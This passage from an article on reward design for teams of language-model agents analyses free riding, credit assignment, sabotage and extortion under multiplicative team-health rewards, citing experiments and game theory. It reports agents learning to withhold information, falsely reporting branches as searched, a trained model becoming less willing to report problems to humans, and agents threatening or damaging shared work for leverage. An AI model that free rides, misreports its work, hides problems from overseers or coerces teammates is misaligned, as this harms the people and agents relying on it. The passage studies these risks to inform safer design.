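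Sending a number helps only the sender's teammates. Late in training under the individual reward, agents that never sent a message were correct 5.6% of the time, compared with 1.8% for agents that sent at least one. This is partly because, if exactly one agent stays silent, only that agent can collect all four numbers. Its team succeeded about 6 percentage points less often than other teams working on the same problem. The scoring may have discouraged sharing a little further, because it compared each agent with all the agents that attempted the problem, including its own teammates.

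The agents don't seem to have reasoned their way to sending nothing. Agents that never sent a message mentioned reward or credit in only 1% of their turns and planned to send their number in 47%. Many got distracted. When a teammate's message arrived during an agent's first stretch of thinking, the agent sent nothing 54% of the time, compared with 16% otherwise. Under the individual reward, nothing in training pushed the agents to correct this.

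Both versions also used the same prompt, which stated that all the agents would share one reward. Agents therefore learned to free ride while their instructions described a team reward. A designer who looks for selfish arguments in the agents' reasoning could miss this kind of free riding.

Jha and colleagues trained the swarms with four agents and then tested them with more. The shared reward beat the individual reward by 85 percentage points with six agents, 55 with eight and 18 with twelve, and every method struggled with sixteen. Some decline is normal for a weakest-link task. If each number reaches a given agent 95% of the time, that agent has the full set 86% of the time in a team of four but only 46% in a team of sixteen. Perfectly aligned rewards don't remove this problem, because it comes from unreliable work rather than selfishness. Similarly, in 71% of the failures that remained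 late in training under the shared reward, an agent had every number but wrote one down wrongly.

### When one agent is enough

In the maze task, one of 27 dead ends is the exit. The swarm succeeds as soon as any agent reaches it, which makes this a best-shot task. Agents can save effort by telling one another which branches they are searching and which they have finished.

Here, swarms trained on the shared reward succeeded 90% of the time and swarms trained on the individual reward 91%, a difference small enough to be chance. A swarm with the shared reward but no messages succeeded 70% of the time. Four agents that had trained alone and searched independently found the exit 80% of the time.

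Jha and colleagues explain that any agent could reach the exit, so teammates' reports helped each agent earn its own reward. But only the first agent to get there received the individual reward, so an agent's helpful report could also have let a teammate win it. The agents didn't learn to exploit this competition during training.

One likely reason is that the agents had already learned to share information. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers trained the model on scripted examples in which explorers announced their branches and reported dead ends. Both versions started at 85% success, and the swarms with the shared reward kept using the two kinds of message from the script. So the result shows that individual rewards preserved a useful habit, but not that they would create one. Without the scripted examples, even swarms with the shared reward reached only 14% success, about the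 same as independent agents also trained without them.

Agents sometimes reported that a branch was empty when they had searched only part of it, and training on the shared reward was also slow to correct this. When an agent read such a report about the branch containing the exit, its team succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 89% for other teams. The share of teams in which an agent read any false report of this kind fell from 12% early in training to 10% late in training, a drop that could be due to chance. A false report affects only some attempts, and the reward applies to everything that all four agents wrote, so it provides little information about which report caused a failure.

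These comparisons rest on two tasks, models with at most 1.7 billion parameters, and a single training run for each method. Each percentage comes from testing one trained model six times, so it doesn't show how much the result would change with a second training run. The gap between 93% and 13% is very large, and the message records show how it arose, but the smaller differences in the maze are less certain.

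### What *u* × *H* would pay in the number task

Suppose an agent's individual score is 1 if its own list is correct and 0 if not, ignoring the token discount. The effect of multiplying this score by team health then depends on how the designer defines health.

| Team health | Reward to a silent agent with the only correct list | Reward to each agent if all share and all are correct |
|---|---|---|
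| 1 if at least one list is correct | 1 | 1 |
| Share of lists that are correct | 0.25 | 1 |
| 1 only if every list is correct | 0 | 1 |

Jha and colleagues count a team as successful if any of its agents has a correct list. *H* is therefore 1 whenever *u* is 1, so *u* × *H* equals the individual reward *u*, under which the agents stopped sharing. A designer who uses *u* × *H* with such a best-shot measure of health could wrongly believe that the agents have a stake in the team.

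The strictest definition, which requires all four agents to be right, removes the reward for silence but gives agents very little to learn from at the start. If each agent were right 3% of the time, independently of the others, all four would be right less than once in a million attempts. If the reward were based on the share of correct lists, agents would receive some reward for the first correct list and more for each additional one.

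Even then, an agent would get no reward for a message that helped its teammates unless its own list was also correct. With the fully shared reward, it is rewarded for that message as soon as any teammate uses it. This difference matters most early in training, when agents might learn to send their numbers well before they learn to collect everybody else's.

### When nobody can see who helped

An agent may fail to cooperate even when it loses nothing by cooperating, as in Yadav and colleagues' information-sharing game. Malenfant and Richards studied this in *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, using the shared key described earlier. Each of two agents earns 0.5 for opening its own door and another 1 if both doors open. An agent that has opened its door no longer needs the key, but its partner can't tell that it has left the key behind. Malenfant and Richards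 call such an act a hidden gift.

All nine learning algorithms tested, including several that other researchers had designed specifically for assigning credit in teams, produced agents that opened both doors less often than agents that moved at random. Random agents sometimes drop the key by accident, whereas most of the trained agents almost stopped dropping it. Three of the algorithms still produced agents that opened their own doors, so these agents had learned to earn the individual reward but lost the collective one.

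Telling agents whether they held the key and whether their door was open didn't help. Giving each agent a record of its own last action helped policy gradient, a simple method. Its agents could then connect the collective reward with having dropped the key, and they did much better than random, although success varied widely. The three more elaborate methods given the same information still failed.

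A further correction, which adjusts for the collective reward's dependence on a partner that is also learning, made success more consistent. Each agent can calculate a version of this correction from its own behaviour alone, but it needs the individual and collective rewards as separate quantities. A designer using *u* × *H* would therefore need to record both factors, not just their product.

Multiplication could also make this task harder. If health is 1 when both doors are open and 0 otherwise, an agent earns nothing for opening its own door until its partner has opened one too. Malenfant and Richards found that removing either the individual or the collective reward reduced success, which suggests that the early individual reward helps agents learn what the key is for. A minimum health of, say, 0.5 would preserve part of that early reward.

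Much upkeep in a shared repository resembles a hidden gift. An agent that finds a test working cannot tell that a teammate repaired it an hour earlier, and the teammate may never see the failure it prevented. To learn to do such upkeep, agents would need a record of their own past repairs, and the designer would need to measure the repository's health late enough to include their benefit.

### Tying the reward to the worst-off agent

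*Incentivising cooperation by judging a group's performance by its weakest member* (Schossau, Shirmohammadi and Hintze, 2025) compared three team rewards in a simple foraging game. Four agents collected food on a grid and could hand it to one another. At the end, all four received the same reward, which was the average, lowest or highest of the amounts they had each collected. The researchers trained agents both with Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the reward from each action, and with a genetic algorithm, which copies successful agents and makes random changes to the copies. They repeated each experiment 40 times.

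When one policy controlled the whole group, total food didn't differ significantly between the average and lowest rewards, and it was higher under both than under the highest reward. Agents divided the food most evenly under the lowest reward and least evenly under the highest, where one agent typically collected much more than the rest. The lowest reward also worked best in a second task, in which agents crossed an intersection.

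This result is encouraging for weakest-link rewards, but the experiment makes cooperation easy because a single policy controls all four agents and has no teammates to exploit. None of the three rewards depends only on an agent's own food, so the experiment doesn't compare these agents with selfish ones. Sharing a policy doesn't prevent free riding if each copy earns a separate reward. The copies in the s3 swarms also shared one set of weights, and they still learned to withhold their numbers under individual rewards.

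Under *u* × *H*, successful agents would have a reason to help a struggling teammate if team health were the lowest individual score. Suppose four agents have scores of 0.8, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.2 and can transfer part of a score, as the foragers could hand over food. The best agent earns 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. If it gives 0.3 to the worst agent, both have 0.5, and its reward rises to 0.25. If health were the average score, the same gift would leave health at 0.55 and reduce the giver's reward from 0.44 to 0.275.

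Free riding could reappear if agents leave the rescue to each other. The two agents in the middle would gain more than the giver, because their rewards would rise from 0.12 to 0.30 without their giving anything. Either of them would also gain by giving if nobody else did, but would gain more if another agent gave instead.

### Lazy agents and the problem of credit

An agent may also do little because its teammates already earn the shared reward. Sunehag and colleagues called this the lazy agent problem in 2017, when they introduced value decomposition, one of the methods that later failed the key task. Once one agent has learned something useful, a second agent's clumsy early attempts can get in its way and lower the shared reward, so training discourages the second agent from trying.

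How easily a lazy agent goes unnoticed depends on the combination rule. Suppose each of four agents can do its job 80% of the time. Under a best-shot rule, three agents succeed 99.2% of the time and a fourth raises this only to 99.8%, so the reward is almost the same whether or not the fourth agent works. Under a weakest-link rule, the team succeeds 41% of the time if all four try and never succeeds if one of them doesn't.

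But doing little isn't always a fault. With the s3 discount and every active agent using its full token budget, those four agents would earn an average of 0.75. If the fourth did nothing, the team would earn 0.81, because the tokens saved would be worth more than the successes lost. Schossau and colleagues also point out that when only the highest score counts, agents that collect little food may be keeping out of the way or passing food to the agent whose score counts.

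A fully shared reward doesn't separate one agent's contribution from another's, so training relies on averaging over many attempts. If a successful team had an idle member, training reinforces the idleness along with the team's other actions. If idleness made no difference to success, this effect should cancel out over many attempts, but until then it adds noise.

Zarov and colleagues dealt with the noise by using large batches. They compared 16 attempts at each task and raised the number of these groups in each training step from 200 to 900 during training. They note that the developers of Kimi K2.5 avoided the problem by training only the coordinating agent and leaving its subagents unchanged. They also point to older work on video games, in which agents trained on the team reward alone matched agents trained with methods for assigning credit. Estimating each agent's contribution therefore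 isn't always necessary. But these results don't show that a plain team reward would work with hundreds of agents, and Zarov and colleagues doubt that their method would be enough at that size.

The main alternative is to reward each agent for its marginal contribution, which is the team's result minus what it would have been without that agent's work. In the earlier model, with four agents and health as the average of their upkeep, rewards under *u* × *H* add up to 1 if every agent puts half its effort into upkeep. An agent that stops doing upkeep raises its own reward from 0.25 to 0.375 but lowers the total to 0.9375. If the designer instead rewarded each agent for the difference its upkeep made to the total, the agent would receive 0.0625 for continuing and nothing for stopping. An agent would then gain from more upkeep exactly when the team did, and upkeep of 0.5 would become an equilibrium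 in place of 0.2.

This method requires an estimate of what the result would have been without the agent's work. The designer can rerun the task without that work, which takes a lot of computation, or train a model to predict the result, which can be wrong. In the example, overstating health by 5% in one of the two cases would change the estimated contribution by about 0.05, nearly as much as the actual contribution. The method can still reduce noise if the estimate is good, because subtracting the result without the agent removes much of the variation that comes from its teammates. This is consistent with the noise measurements described earlier from *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs*.

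Marginal contributions can also be misleading when agents' work overlaps. If two agents both find the exit of a maze, removing either one changes nothing, so neither gets any credit. This could teach both agents that searching is pointless, even though the team needs at least one of them to search. In the number task, removing any agent's number makes the team fail, so all four get credit for the whole success. This does no harm, because the agents' training rewards don't have to add up to the team's reward.

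*Everyone Contributes!* (Liang, Qu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method called MAC-SPGG, which changes both the reward and the order in which agents act. Language models contribute to a task one after another, and each sees the work of those before it. Varian's analysis suggests that under an ordinary summation reward, the first agent would do less and leave the rest to those that follow. MAC-SPGG redesigns the reward so that making an effort is the only equilibrium, provided that its parameters fall within certain limits. The proof assumes that agents reason backwards from the last move to work out their best choice, so it doesn't guarantee that models learning by trial and error will behave the same way.

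### Whether cooperation carries over

Agents that learn to cooperate on one set of tasks might not cooperate on others. The best evidence on this comes from Zarov and colleagues, who trained a large model, Avalon-M1-Mini, on the summed rewards of its whole organisation and then tested it in games that weren't part of training.

The model has 120 billion parameters. It was first trained on about 38,000 examples produced by another model, then went through 200 steps of reinforcement learning in 147 environments, including software projects, scientific tasks and simulated trading. Each organisation had a time limit, so agents could raise the total by working in parallel. The limit rose from two hours to just over five. A penalty for hiring fewer specialists than the budget allowed kept the model from working alone.

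During training, the model's average score on 16 benchmarks rose from 46.3% to 51.8%. By the end, organisations with up to eight specialists beat a single agent on 12 of the 16 benchmarks, and their average score across all 16 was 3.6 percentage points higher. Letting the single agent think for longer recovered about four-fifths of the gain, but organisations reached similar scores in about a third of the time.

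Specialists also appeared more helpful. The share of team runs in which at least one specialist planned or offered to help a teammate rose from 10% to about 60%. In one late run, a specialist in a sports-betting task noticed that a teammate's model was missing from the shared files, asked how it was going and offered to help. The share of organisations in which one member reviewed another's work rose from 40% to 67%. Both changes are natural under a summed reward, because an agent earns as much from a teammate's progress as from its own. But the runs also became longer, which gave agents more time to make offers, and an offer doesn't always lead to useful help.

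Time spent coordinating is the closest thing to upkeep in these organisations. In organisations with two to four specialists, runs earned the most when coordination took 5–15% of working time. With five to eight specialists, the best range was 15–20%. Runs with almost no coordination, or more than 40%, did worse than average. The differences were small, and harder problems may have required more coordination, so these figures don't establish an ideal level.

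Zarov and colleagues then ran versions of the model saved at different stages of training through several games. The table shows the main results.

| Game | Measure | Result during training |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods | Average contribution | 49% at step 50, 81% at step 100, 31% at step 150, 51% at step 200 |
| Public goods with punishment | Average contribution | 94–97% throughout |
| Stag hunt | Agents choosing the cooperative option | Fell from 98% to 56% |
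| Two rival teams | Tokens spent against the other team | Fell from 56% to about 2%, then rose to 10–12% |

In the public goods game, which adds contributions together, contributions peaked at step 100 and ended training at about their step 50 level, so they collapsed only relative to that peak. Agents started each game generously at every stage of training, but later versions gave less as the game went on. From step 150 onwards, nobody contributed in the final round in 71% of runs, compared with 23% at step 100.

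The stag hunt shows a steadier decline. Eight agents each choose between hare, which guarantees 4 tokens, and stag, which pays more but only if at least six of them choose it. The game resembles a weakest-link task that can tolerate two failures. Later versions mentioned the safety of the guaranteed payoff more often in their reasoning, but they didn't use more explicitly selfish language. This looks like the fear that led students in van Huyck and colleagues' experiments to drop to the lowest effort.

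At the end of training, groups still succeeded in about half the rounds. If each agent had independently chosen stag 56% of the time, six or more would have chosen it in only 24% of rounds. Some groups therefore seem to have settled on stag and others on hare, as one would expect in a game with two equilibria.

In the game with rival teams, agents mostly stopped spending to harm the other team, but they kept much of the savings for themselves. The share they kept rose from 20% to about half. Their concern for teammates didn't extend to everyone else, and a pool that would have benefited all eight agents never received more than 1%. In separate safety tests, the model also became less likely to report problems to humans in two of three scenarios.

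In another game, two of eight crew members had to sacrifice themselves so that the air would last for the others. Enough of them left in time at every stage up to step 190. At step 200, in 2 of 30 runs, most of the agents chosen by lot refused to go, nobody else volunteered, and the air ran out with six or seven still aboard. Only two runs ended this way, but they illustrate the weakness of relying on volunteers when no rule compels anyone to go.

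Zarov and colleagues conclude that the model cooperates when the rules enforce cooperation or when cooperating benefits the model within the same game, but less reliably when cooperation depends on trust. They didn't train a comparable model to work alone, so the changes may come from reinforcement learning in general rather than from the shared reward.

A fully shared reward may also teach agents little about sacrifice, because they never have to choose between their own reward and the team's, as they would in a public goods game. Under *u* × *H*, agents would face that choice in every training attempt. But with health as the average, they would practise the equilibrium, in which a team of four does less than half the upkeep that would be best for the team. No study has tested which kind of training carries over better.

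In the public goods game, the possibility of punishment affected contributions more than the stage of training did. Even the version that contributed 31% without punishment contributed at least 94% when other agents could punish it.

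## When an agent gains by damaging the team or threatening to

Real agents can often do more harm to their team than leaving the upkeep to others, which was the worst they could do in the model so far. A coding agent that can repair a shared test can usually delete it too, and an agent that can damage the repository can also threaten to. Under *u* × *H*, whether an agent gains by doing damage or by threatening it depends mostly on the agent's own score.

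### Agents with nothing to lose

An agent with an individual score of zero loses nothing when team health falls. An agent with a score of −0.5 gains, because a fall in health from 0.9 to 0.2 raises its reward from −0.45 to −0.10.

Scores can fall below zero when a designer deducts penalties, for example for failed tests or computing time, or subtracts the average score before multiplying by health. In the second case, an attempt that scores 0.4 against an average of 0.6 counts as −0.2. It earns −0.18 if health is 0.9 but −0.04 if health is 0.2, so training would favour bad work that also harms the team over equally bad work that doesn't. Multiplying first and subtracting the average afterwards avoids this.

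An agent with a score at or near zero gains nothing from damage itself, but it also loses little from it. Suppose an agent with a score of 0.1 can double it by taking a shortcut that cuts health from 0.9 to 0.5. Its reward rises from 0.09 to 0.10, while the reward of a teammate with a score of 0.8 falls from 0.72 to 0.40. Doubling its own score raises the agent's reward as long as health falls by less than half.

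A designer can deal with zero and negative scores by adding a constant *c* to every individual score before multiplying. If *c* is larger than the worst penalty, every agent loses when health falls. The reward (*u* + *c*) × *H* equals *u* × *H* + *cH*, so the constant works like an additive team term. In the earlier averaging model, it raises equilibrium upkeep from 1/(*n* + 1) to (1 + *c*)/(*n* + 1). With four agents and *c* = 0.5, each agent's upkeep rises from 0.2 to 0.3. If *c* is above 1.5, the four agents do more upkeep than is best for the team. An agent that achieves nothing on its own task still earns *cH* from its teammates' work.

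### When training compares teammates with one another

The multiplication by *H* can also cancel out during training. A designer might calculate each agent's advantage by comparing its reward with its teammates' rewards, instead of with rewards from separate attempts, and dividing by the spread of the team's rewards. Every reward in the team contains the same *H*, so the division removes it and leaves the agents competing on their individual scores.

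Suppose four teammates score 0.8, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.2. An agent with a score of 0.6 has an advantage of 0.23. If it sabotages the best agent's work and cuts that score from 0.8 to 0.4, its advantage rises to 0.90, although its own score hasn't changed. The advantage would rise by the same amount even if the sabotage also cut team health from 0.9 to 0.2.

Leaving out the division doesn't solve the problem. Each agent's advantage is then the gap between its score and the team's average, multiplied by *H*. For the weakest agent, that is −0.35 × *H*, so its advantage rises when health falls. Subtracting an average is normally harmless because the agent's action doesn't affect it, but here damage to health lowers every teammate's reward and therefore the average.

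The designer can avoid this by having several teams attempt the same job and comparing each agent with the agent in the same position on the other teams. An agent that scores 0.6 in a team with a health of 0.9 earns 0.54, while its counterpart with the same score in a team with a health of 0.2 earns 0.12. Training then reinforces the behaviour that went with good health, and an agent gains nothing by making a teammate look worse. The s3 swarms with the shared reward learned from such comparisons.

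*Pay Equality and Industrial Politics* (Lazear, 1989) analyses the same problem in firms that base workers' pay on how they compare with their colleagues. Narrower pay gaps reduce uncooperative behaviour that harms the firm, so some narrowing is efficient even though it may disappoint the better workers. Narrowing the gaps between agents' scores fails as a remedy if the designer then divides by the spread of those scores, because the division cancels the narrowing. Scores of 0.515, 0.505, 0.505 and 0.485 then produce the same advantages as 0.8, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.2.

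Laboratory evidence supports Lazear's argument. *Sabotage in Tournaments* reports that people both worked harder and sabotaged one another more when the gap between the prizes was larger. They did less damage when the experimenters called the damage "sabotage". In *Tournaments and Office Politics* (Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm, 2010), people did a real task, and tournaments increased their effort only when they could not undermine one another. A survey, *Sabotage in contests* (2015), notes that most sabotage targets the most able contestant and that the possibility of sabotage reduces productive effort. In a team of agents, the members that contribute the most would therefore tend to be the targets.

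People may also sabotage teammates to influence future pay. *Equal Pay for Unequal Work* models a team whose members undermine one another so that the owner will choose a reward structure that suits them better. Committing to pay everyone the same removes this motive, even when some members contribute more. A fully shared reward is such a commitment, but *u* × *H* is not. If a designer changes how individual scores are calculated after seeing how agents perform, that could create the same motive.

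### How much a threat is worth

An agent that would lose by damaging the team may still gain by threatening to. *Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) defines coercion as changing another agent's incentives by threatening and imposing costs. Hostage-taking is coercion in which the cost is a fall in team health.

Suppose two agents have individual scores of 10 and 1, and each agent's reward is its score multiplied by team health, which starts at 1. If either agent cuts health to 0.5, the high scorer loses 5 and the low scorer loses 0.5. The damage therefore hurts the high scorer ten times as much, whichever agent causes it. Agents usually can't transfer reward directly, but they can do each other's work, give up computing time or approve a change they would otherwise reject.

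Suppose the low scorer demands that the high scorer do enough work for it to shift 2 points of individual score from the high scorer to the low scorer. The high scorer would get a reward of 8 if it gave in and 5 if the low scorer carried out the threat. But if the high scorer refuses, the low scorer gets 1 by backing down and only 0.5 by carrying out the threat, so it does better to back down. A high scorer that expects this can ignore the threat.

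The economist Thomas Schelling argued that such a threat works only if the threatener commits itself to carrying it out, for instance by making itself unable to back down. The threatener can also create a risk of damage instead of promising certain damage. A 20% risk that health will halve lowers the low scorer's reward by 0.1 on average and the high scorer's by 1. An agent with a score of zero needs no commitment, because it loses nothing by carrying out the threat. An agent with a negative score would rather carry it out, so its teammates would have to offer it something in return for not doing so.

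*Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extends bargaining theory to cases like this one. Both players first choose threats that they must carry out if they fail to agree. They then agree on a division that gives each player what it would get if the talks failed, plus half of what the two gain by agreeing. If the agents can transfer rewards freely, the example works out as follows.

| Health if talks fail | Rewards if talks fail (high, low) | Agreed rewards (high, low) |
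|---|---|---|
| 1 (no threat) | 10, 1 | 10, 1 |
| 0.5 | 5, 0.5 | 7.75, 3.25 |
| 0 | 0, 0 | 5.5, 5.5 |

The low scorer does best by threatening as much damage as it can. The high scorer has no useful threat, because any fall in health narrows the gap between the two fallback rewards, which weakens its position. Threats give the low scorer leverage because the reward is multiplicative. With an additive reward, *u* + *wH*, a fall in health would lower both agents' rewards by the same amount, so the gap between their fallback rewards would stay at 9 whatever either one threatened, and threats would not change the agreement.

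Transferring points to the low scorer also reduces its leverage. Suppose a transfer of individual scores leaves the agents with 7.75 and 3.25. If the low scorer then carried out another threat to halve health, the high scorer would lose 3.88 and the low scorer 1.63. The ratio of their losses falls from 10 to about 2.4.

Nash's result depends on players being bound to carry out their threats. *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats* (Abreu and Pearce, 2015) finds that this requirement is much less of a problem when two players meet repeatedly and can sign contracts. Agents that share a repository for months are closer to that setting than to a single negotiation.

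Adding a constant to the individual scores also makes threats less credible. With *c* = 10, the low scorer would lose 5.5 by halving health, compared with 0.5 before. The gap between the two agents' rewards is unchanged, so in Nash's model an agent whose threat was truly binding would gain just as much. Putting all tasks on a similar scale reduces that gap. Between agents with scores of 0.9 and 0.6, a binding threat to halve health would move only 0.075 from the higher scorer to the lower.

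### What one agent can withdraw

These examples assume that one agent can halve team health. If an agent can only stop its own upkeep, the damage depends on the combination rule. The figures in the table are original calculations that start from the best equilibrium for each rule in the earlier four-agent model.

| Combination rule | Health before and after | Reward of the agent that stops | Reward of each teammate |
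|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.20 to 0.15 | 0.16 to 0.15 | 0.16 to 0.12 |
| Geometric mean | 0.20 to 0 | 0.16 to 0 | 0.16 to 0 |
| Weakest-link | 0.50 to 0 | 0.25 to 0 | 0.25 to 0 |
| Best-shot, if the contributor stops | 0.50 to 0 | 0.25 to 0 | 0.50 to 0 |

Under the average, withdrawing upkeep reduces each teammate's reward by only 0.04, but the agent itself loses just 0.01. At the equilibrium, a little less upkeep hardly changes an agent's own reward, whereas its teammates bear the full effect of the fall in health.

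Under the geometric mean and the weakest-link rule, any one agent can reduce everybody's reward to zero, and the others can't make up for it. An agent that carries out this threat loses its whole reward too, so when scores are equal, it loses as much as each of the others. Agents with very unequal scores would be in the same position as the pair with 10 and 1.

Under the best-shot rule, only the contributor has anything to withdraw, and a teammate can replace it. Stepping in would cut that teammate's reward from 0.50 to 0.25, so it would give up at most 0.25 to keep the contributor working. The contributor would gain by being replaced, because it would then receive 0.50 without doing upkeep. It has good reason to stop and wait for a teammate to step in, and so does whoever takes over.

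Deliberate damage isn't limited in this way, because an agent with permission to delete the shared tests might reduce health to zero under any combination rule. Restricting what each agent can delete or overwrite therefore limits threats without changing any agent's reward.

### Extortion in repeated games

In a repeated game, an agent can build a threat into the way it responds to others, without announcing it. Press and Dyson discovered strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma that fix how one player's average payoff relates to the other's, whatever the other player does. An extortionate strategy of this kind always cooperates a little less than its partner, but the partner can raise its own payoff only by cooperating.

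In *Zero-determinant alliances in multiplayer social dilemmas* (2014), Hilbe, Traulsen and colleagues extended these strategies to groups. In one of their games, each player either keeps a unit or contributes it, and the group multiplies the contributions and splits the total equally. Suppose four players use a multiplier of 1.6, and one wants to gain twice as much as the others do on average, measured from the payoff when nobody contributes. If the other three all contributed in the last round, this player contributes with probability 0.7 if it contributed too, and 0.4 if it didn't. If nobody contributed, it keeps its unit.

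When the other three players always contribute, the extorting player contributes in 57% of rounds. It gains 0.86 per round, and the others gain 0.43 each. If everyone always contributed, each player would gain 0.60. The other three would gain nothing if they all stopped contributing, so as a group they do best to tolerate the extortion.

A single player can't raise this ratio without limit. With a multiplier of 1.6, the cap under the formula that Hilbe, Traulsen and colleagues derive is 6 in a group of four, about 2.9 in a group of twenty and 2.7 in a very large group. At that multiplier, an alliance that follows a joint strategy has no cap once it includes at least 37.5% of the group. In the volunteer's dilemma, which is a best-shot game, even a large alliance faces a cap, because any outsider can guarantee itself the benefit minus the cost by volunteering.

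The same theory applies to *u* × *H* if health is the average and each agent chooses an upkeep of either 0 or 0.5. With four agents, the conditions for an enforceable strategy cap the ratio at 1.2 for one agent and 1.33 for an alliance of two. To see why, suppose only one teammate does upkeep. The extortioner and the two free-riding teammates each earn 0.125, while the contributor earns 0.0625. The three teammates average 0.104, so the extortioner earns only 1.2 times their average. In the game with contributions, the lone contributor makes a loss, which allows a much higher ratio.

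This cap applies only to what an agent can guarantee itself, so an agent can earn more if its teammates let it. If it does no upkeep while the other three stay at 0.5, it earns twice as much as each of them. The calculation also gives all the agents the same ability, so it leaves out the leverage that a low scorer has over a high scorer.

Extortion can help cooperation begin. *Evolutionary performance of zero-determinant strategies in multiplayer games* (Hilbe, Wu and colleagues, 2015) simulated players that copied strategies that earned more. In small groups, extortioners could establish themselves among players that never cooperated, and generous players could then replace the extortioners. Generous strategies were the most common in groups of fewer than six, while selfish ones did better in larger groups.

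### When people give in to extortion

People resist extortion even when resisting lowers their own earnings. Hilbe et al. (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma*, had people play against a computer program. The extortionate version earned more than its human partners, but people eventually punished it by cooperating less, which reduced the program's earnings more than their own. The program couldn't respond by becoming fairer.

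Human extortioners could have done so, but a reward for winning stopped them. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* (Becks and Milinski, 2019), pairs of students played 49 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. In some pairs, a player could win an extra €10 by earning at least 10% more than their partner. Players cooperated 55% of the time without the bonus and 35% of the time with it. The share of rounds in which neither player cooperated rose from 24% to about 45%.

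Partners often refused to cooperate with the extortioners, but the extortioners didn't become more cooperative. The extortioners earned less from the game itself than generous players did in the pairs without a bonus, so extortion was profitable only because of the €10 bonus. Like that bonus, comparing agents with their own teammates during training rewards an agent for doing better than its team, so it could encourage threats as well as sabotage.

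The information available to the other players also matters. *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* (D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo, 2021) used a game in which partners changed every round and one player, in the stronger role, could profit by cooperating only part of the time. When partners could see how often that player had cooperated in the past, 34% of players in the stronger role earned more than they would have from full cooperation. This rose to 59% when players chose a fixed strategy in advance. When partners could see only the player's last action, nobody in the stronger role earned more than the full-cooperation payoff.

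A visible record lets a player build a reputation for cooperating, say, 75% of the time. Partners can accept that and punish anything lower. They can't do this after seeing only one action, because a refusal looks the same whether the player refuses a quarter of the time or always. Records of who contributed what can therefore support extortion, even though they also made it easier to reward high contributors in the groups that bargained over a weakest-link surplus.

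*Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* (Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski, 2016) reports that unequal power made extortion much more common. In the experiment, one player played the prisoner's dilemma with two others at once. In some groups, this central player could replace one of them with a waiting player every ten rounds. Of the 29 central players with this power, 13 met the paper's definition of an extortioner, compared with 1 of the 17 without it.

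The extortioners cooperated 37% of the time and their partners 59%. The extortioners earned 27.1 cents per interaction, compared with 22.1 for the other central players who could replace people, while their partners earned 16.1. Few people resisted, and most of those who did were soon replaced. A coordinating agent that can dismiss its specialists has similar power, though 16 of the 29 central players chose not to exploit theirs.

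Groups may choose extortioners to act for them. In *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion* (Milinski, Hilbe and colleagues, 2016), groups elected representatives to play a game in which everyone risked a shared loss, and selfish players were more likely to be elected.

### Mutual hostages

The ability to hurt one another can also support trust. *Credible Commitments* (Williamson, 1983) distinguishes credible threats, which one side makes to gain an advantage, from credible commitments, in which both sides put something at risk to protect their relationship. Two firms might each make an investment that would be worthless if the other walked away. Each firm's investment is then a hostage held by the other, so neither has much reason to cheat.

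Team health can work in the same way. When two agents have equal scores, a fall in health reduces both agents' rewards by the same amount, so in Nash's model neither gains an advantage by threatening to damage it. Each still has something to lose if cooperation ends. Whether *H* commits both agents to cooperating or gives one a threat to use against the other depends largely on how equal their scores are.

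In the averaging model, for example, four agents that work together repeatedly could agree to do 0.5 upkeep each and return to 0.2 permanently if any agent does less. An agent that keeps the agreement earns 0.25 per round, while one that cheats earns 0.375 once and then 0.16 per round. Keeping the agreement gives a higher expected total reward if the chance of another round is always at least 58%. The threat is credible because 0.2 is the equilibrium, so no agent gains by abandoning the punishment on its own.

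Under the geometric mean, the agents can make the harsher threat of stopping all upkeep, because no upkeep by anyone is also an equilibrium. An agent that cheats then earns 0.32 once and nothing afterwards, so a 21% chance of another round is enough to sustain the agreement. This threat is also more dangerous, because the agents lose all later rewards if they mistake bad luck or a faulty measurement for cheating.

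### Adding a floor

A designer worried about threats might limit how much of an agent's reward depends on team health. With a floor *a*, the reward becomes *R* = *u* × (*a* + (1 − *a*)*H*). An agent then keeps a share *a* of its individual score even if health falls to zero. The floor also preserves some training signal when the team fails.

Raising the floor weakens threats only slowly. With scores of 10 and 1 and a floor of 0.1, if health falls from 1 to 0, the high scorer loses 9 and the low scorer 0.9, so the high scorer still loses ten times as much. In Nash's model, the low scorer gets 5.05 by making its most damaging threat, compared with 5.50 without a floor. Reducing this to 3.25 would require a floor of 0.5.

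Upkeep falls much faster. In the averaging model, each agent's equilibrium upkeep becomes

*e* = (1 − *a*(*n* + 1)) / ((1 − *a*)(*n* + 1))

and drops to zero once *a* reaches 1/(*n* + 1). Under the weakest-link rule, the floor lowers the highest level of upkeep that agents can sustain, but less sharply. The table shows both for four agents.

| Floor | Upkeep and health under the average | Reward under the average | Highest upkeep in equilibrium under the weakest-link rule |
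|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.44 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.38 |

Rewards under the average rise as health collapses, because the floor adds more to agents' rewards for their own work than the lost upkeep takes away. A designer who watched only the rewards would think the floor had helped. In larger teams, even lower floors discourage upkeep, and with nine agents a floor of 0.1 ends it entirely. A floor of 0.5 might preserve the early reward that helps agents learn what a shared key is for, but in the averaging model it would end all upkeep in a team of any size.

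Under the weakest-link rule, the floor creates a different problem because agents can earn something without doing any upkeep. With a floor of 0.2, an agent that does none is guaranteed 0.20. Doing 0.375 earns 0.31 if all three teammates do the same, but only 0.125 if any of them does none. An agent that expects each teammate to choose one of these two levels gains on average by doing 0.375 only if the chance that all three will do the same is above 40%. If they choose independently, each has to be at least 74% likely to do so. This brings back some of the fear that undermined coordination in large groups in van Huyck and colleagues' experiments.

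A small floor may still be worthwhile when the team's upkeep needs don't grow with its size, or when upkeep doesn't compete with an agent's own task. If the only aim is to deal with threats, tighter permissions and more equal scores reduce upkeep less than a floor does.

### What language-model agents do

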